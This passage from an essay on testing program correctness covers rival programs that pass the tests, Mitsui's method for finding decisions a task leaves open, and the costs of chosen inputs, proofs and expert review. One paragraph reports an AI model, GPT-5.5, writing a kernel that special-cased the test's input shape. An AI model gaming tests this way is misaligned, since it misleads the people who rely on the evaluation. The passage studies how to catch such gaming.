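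Roberts also gives a general recipe for building a rival to any broad theory, by adding an effect too weak to notice wherever anyone has looked. Someone can build a rival to a correct program in the same way, by changing it to return 0 for every input that isn't in the tests. *Confirming the Null* (2024) concludes that severe testing is impossible on a strict reading of Mayo's definition, because such a rival always exists. *The Combinatorics of Falsification and Hypothesis Testing* (2022) adds the practical difficulty that severity depends on the probability of the data if the claim is false, and there is no general way to calculate that probability.

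Mayo's answer is to test for specific errors one at a time. Roberts reports Laudan's criticism that this changes the subject, because ruling out several errors doesn't show that the whole theory is true. For an evaluator, that criticism limits what a pass can establish, but it is still useful to know that a program doesn't make any of six common mistakes. An evaluator who rejected a program just because some rival could pass the same tests would have to reject every correct program.

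The objection matters more when the unlisted rivals are more plausible. A program that works only on the test inputs is unlikely to arise by accident, but a system with access to those inputs can write one, as GPT-5.5 did when its ReLU kernel treated the test's input shape as a special case. Hiding the inputs makes such rivals much less likely. If the program also passes on random inputs, that limits how common an unlisted mistake can be, at least within the range from which the evaluator draws them.

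An evaluator can also estimate how well the chosen inputs catch unlisted mistakes. One way is to leave a whole kind of mistake out of the list, choose the inputs, and then count how many mistakes of that kind they expose.

### Decisions that the task leaves open

In the worked example, the task made clear that every score counts equally. If the requester had asked only for "the average across the two groups", the mean of the group means would also be a defensible answer. The table with 17 would then give 7 under one reading of the request and 6.33 under the other, and the evaluator would have to ask which reading the requester meant.

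*Pinning Decisions Before Failure* (Mitsui, 2026) studies such unstated decisions using 40 short programming tasks. Each task deliberately leaves one question open and comes with two reference programs that implement different answers. Three models wrote 600 sets of tests from the task descriptions, and 42.7% of the sets contained no test that one reference program passed and the other failed.

One task is to compute the volume of a sphere from its radius, with no instructions for handling a negative radius. Two programs return the same volume for a radius of 3.5, but for a radius of −2, one reports an error and the other returns −33.51.

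In Mitsui's method, a model lists the questions that a task leaves open. For each question, the model writes two throwaway programs meant to differ only in their answer to it, and proposes an input for both. The method keeps the input only if the two programs give different results on it. A person then chooses the right result. The input and chosen result serve both as an instruction to the system that writes the real program and as a test of that program.

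Running the programs matters because a model may name the right question and still propose a useless input. One model suggested the list 3, 1, 2 to test whether a function that finds the smallest number may reorder the list it receives. The function returns 1 whether or not it reorders the list, so a test has to check the list afterwards.

The method produced an input that isolated the planted question for 34 of the 40 tasks with one model and 36 with another. Mitsui then used these inputs to classify 703 programs that models had written separately. The results matched the benchmark's own classification for 96–97% of the programs. All 24 mismatches came from three tasks, where a single input had misled one or both classifiers:

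- In one task, the chosen input separated the two reference programs only because one of them had an unrelated bug. The resulting test would reject ten correct programs.
- In another, a program crashed by accident on a negative number, and the test counted the crash as a deliberate refusal.
- In the third, the benchmark's own input was at fault, because programs that followed a third reading gave the same output on it as one of the reference programs.

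Two or three inputs per decision would make such accidents less likely.

Comparing several solutions from one model is a less reliable way to find these decisions, because a model tends to repeat the same reading (Richter and Papadakis, cited in Mitsui).

The evidence comes from small functions with one planted question each, and Mitsui didn't measure how much of people's time the method takes. It could take a lot. When models reviewed the descriptions of ten tasks, they always found the planted question, but they typically listed seven points per review, and only 17% of all the points were about the planted question.

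### When the effort is worthwhile

Generating targeted tests is fairly cheap. Yu, Cao and colleagues report that their method cost $4.98 for each task in which the new tests exposed a wrong patch, compared with $80 for UTBoost. The tests exposed wrong patches in 251 tasks, for a total of about $1,250. But the researchers also checked the tests by hand, which probably cost more than running the models.

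The benefit of choosing inputs carefully depends on how often the system is wrong. In the tests of GPU kernels, replacing five random inputs with two chosen ones cut the share of held-out faults that passed from 17.1% to 5.2%. If half of 1,000 kernels are wrong and their faults resemble the planted ones, the chosen inputs prevent about 60 false passes. If only ten are wrong, they prevent about one, which may still be worthwhile if a single false pass would do serious harm.

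Sometimes the evaluator can test every possible input instead of choosing some. For example, a circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers has only 65,536 possible inputs, and a computer can test them all quickly.

Proof is better than testing when a rare failure would do serious harm and the requirement is precise enough to state formally. Random tests can't rule out very rare faults, and people choosing inputs by hand may not think of one that exposes the fault. Proof takes longer, though, and it covers only the requirement as written.

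Expert reading is better when there is no program to rerun, or when a derivation relies on a true rule that it never proves. A reader can also spot code that looks for particular test inputs. But experts often disagree. Wu and colleagues describe a study in which 35 professional developers judged 189 patches. Each patch received five judgements, and all five agreed for only 62% of the patches.

A separating input can make an expert's review easier, because deciding whether an average should be 7 or 6.33 is simpler than comparing two long programs line by line.
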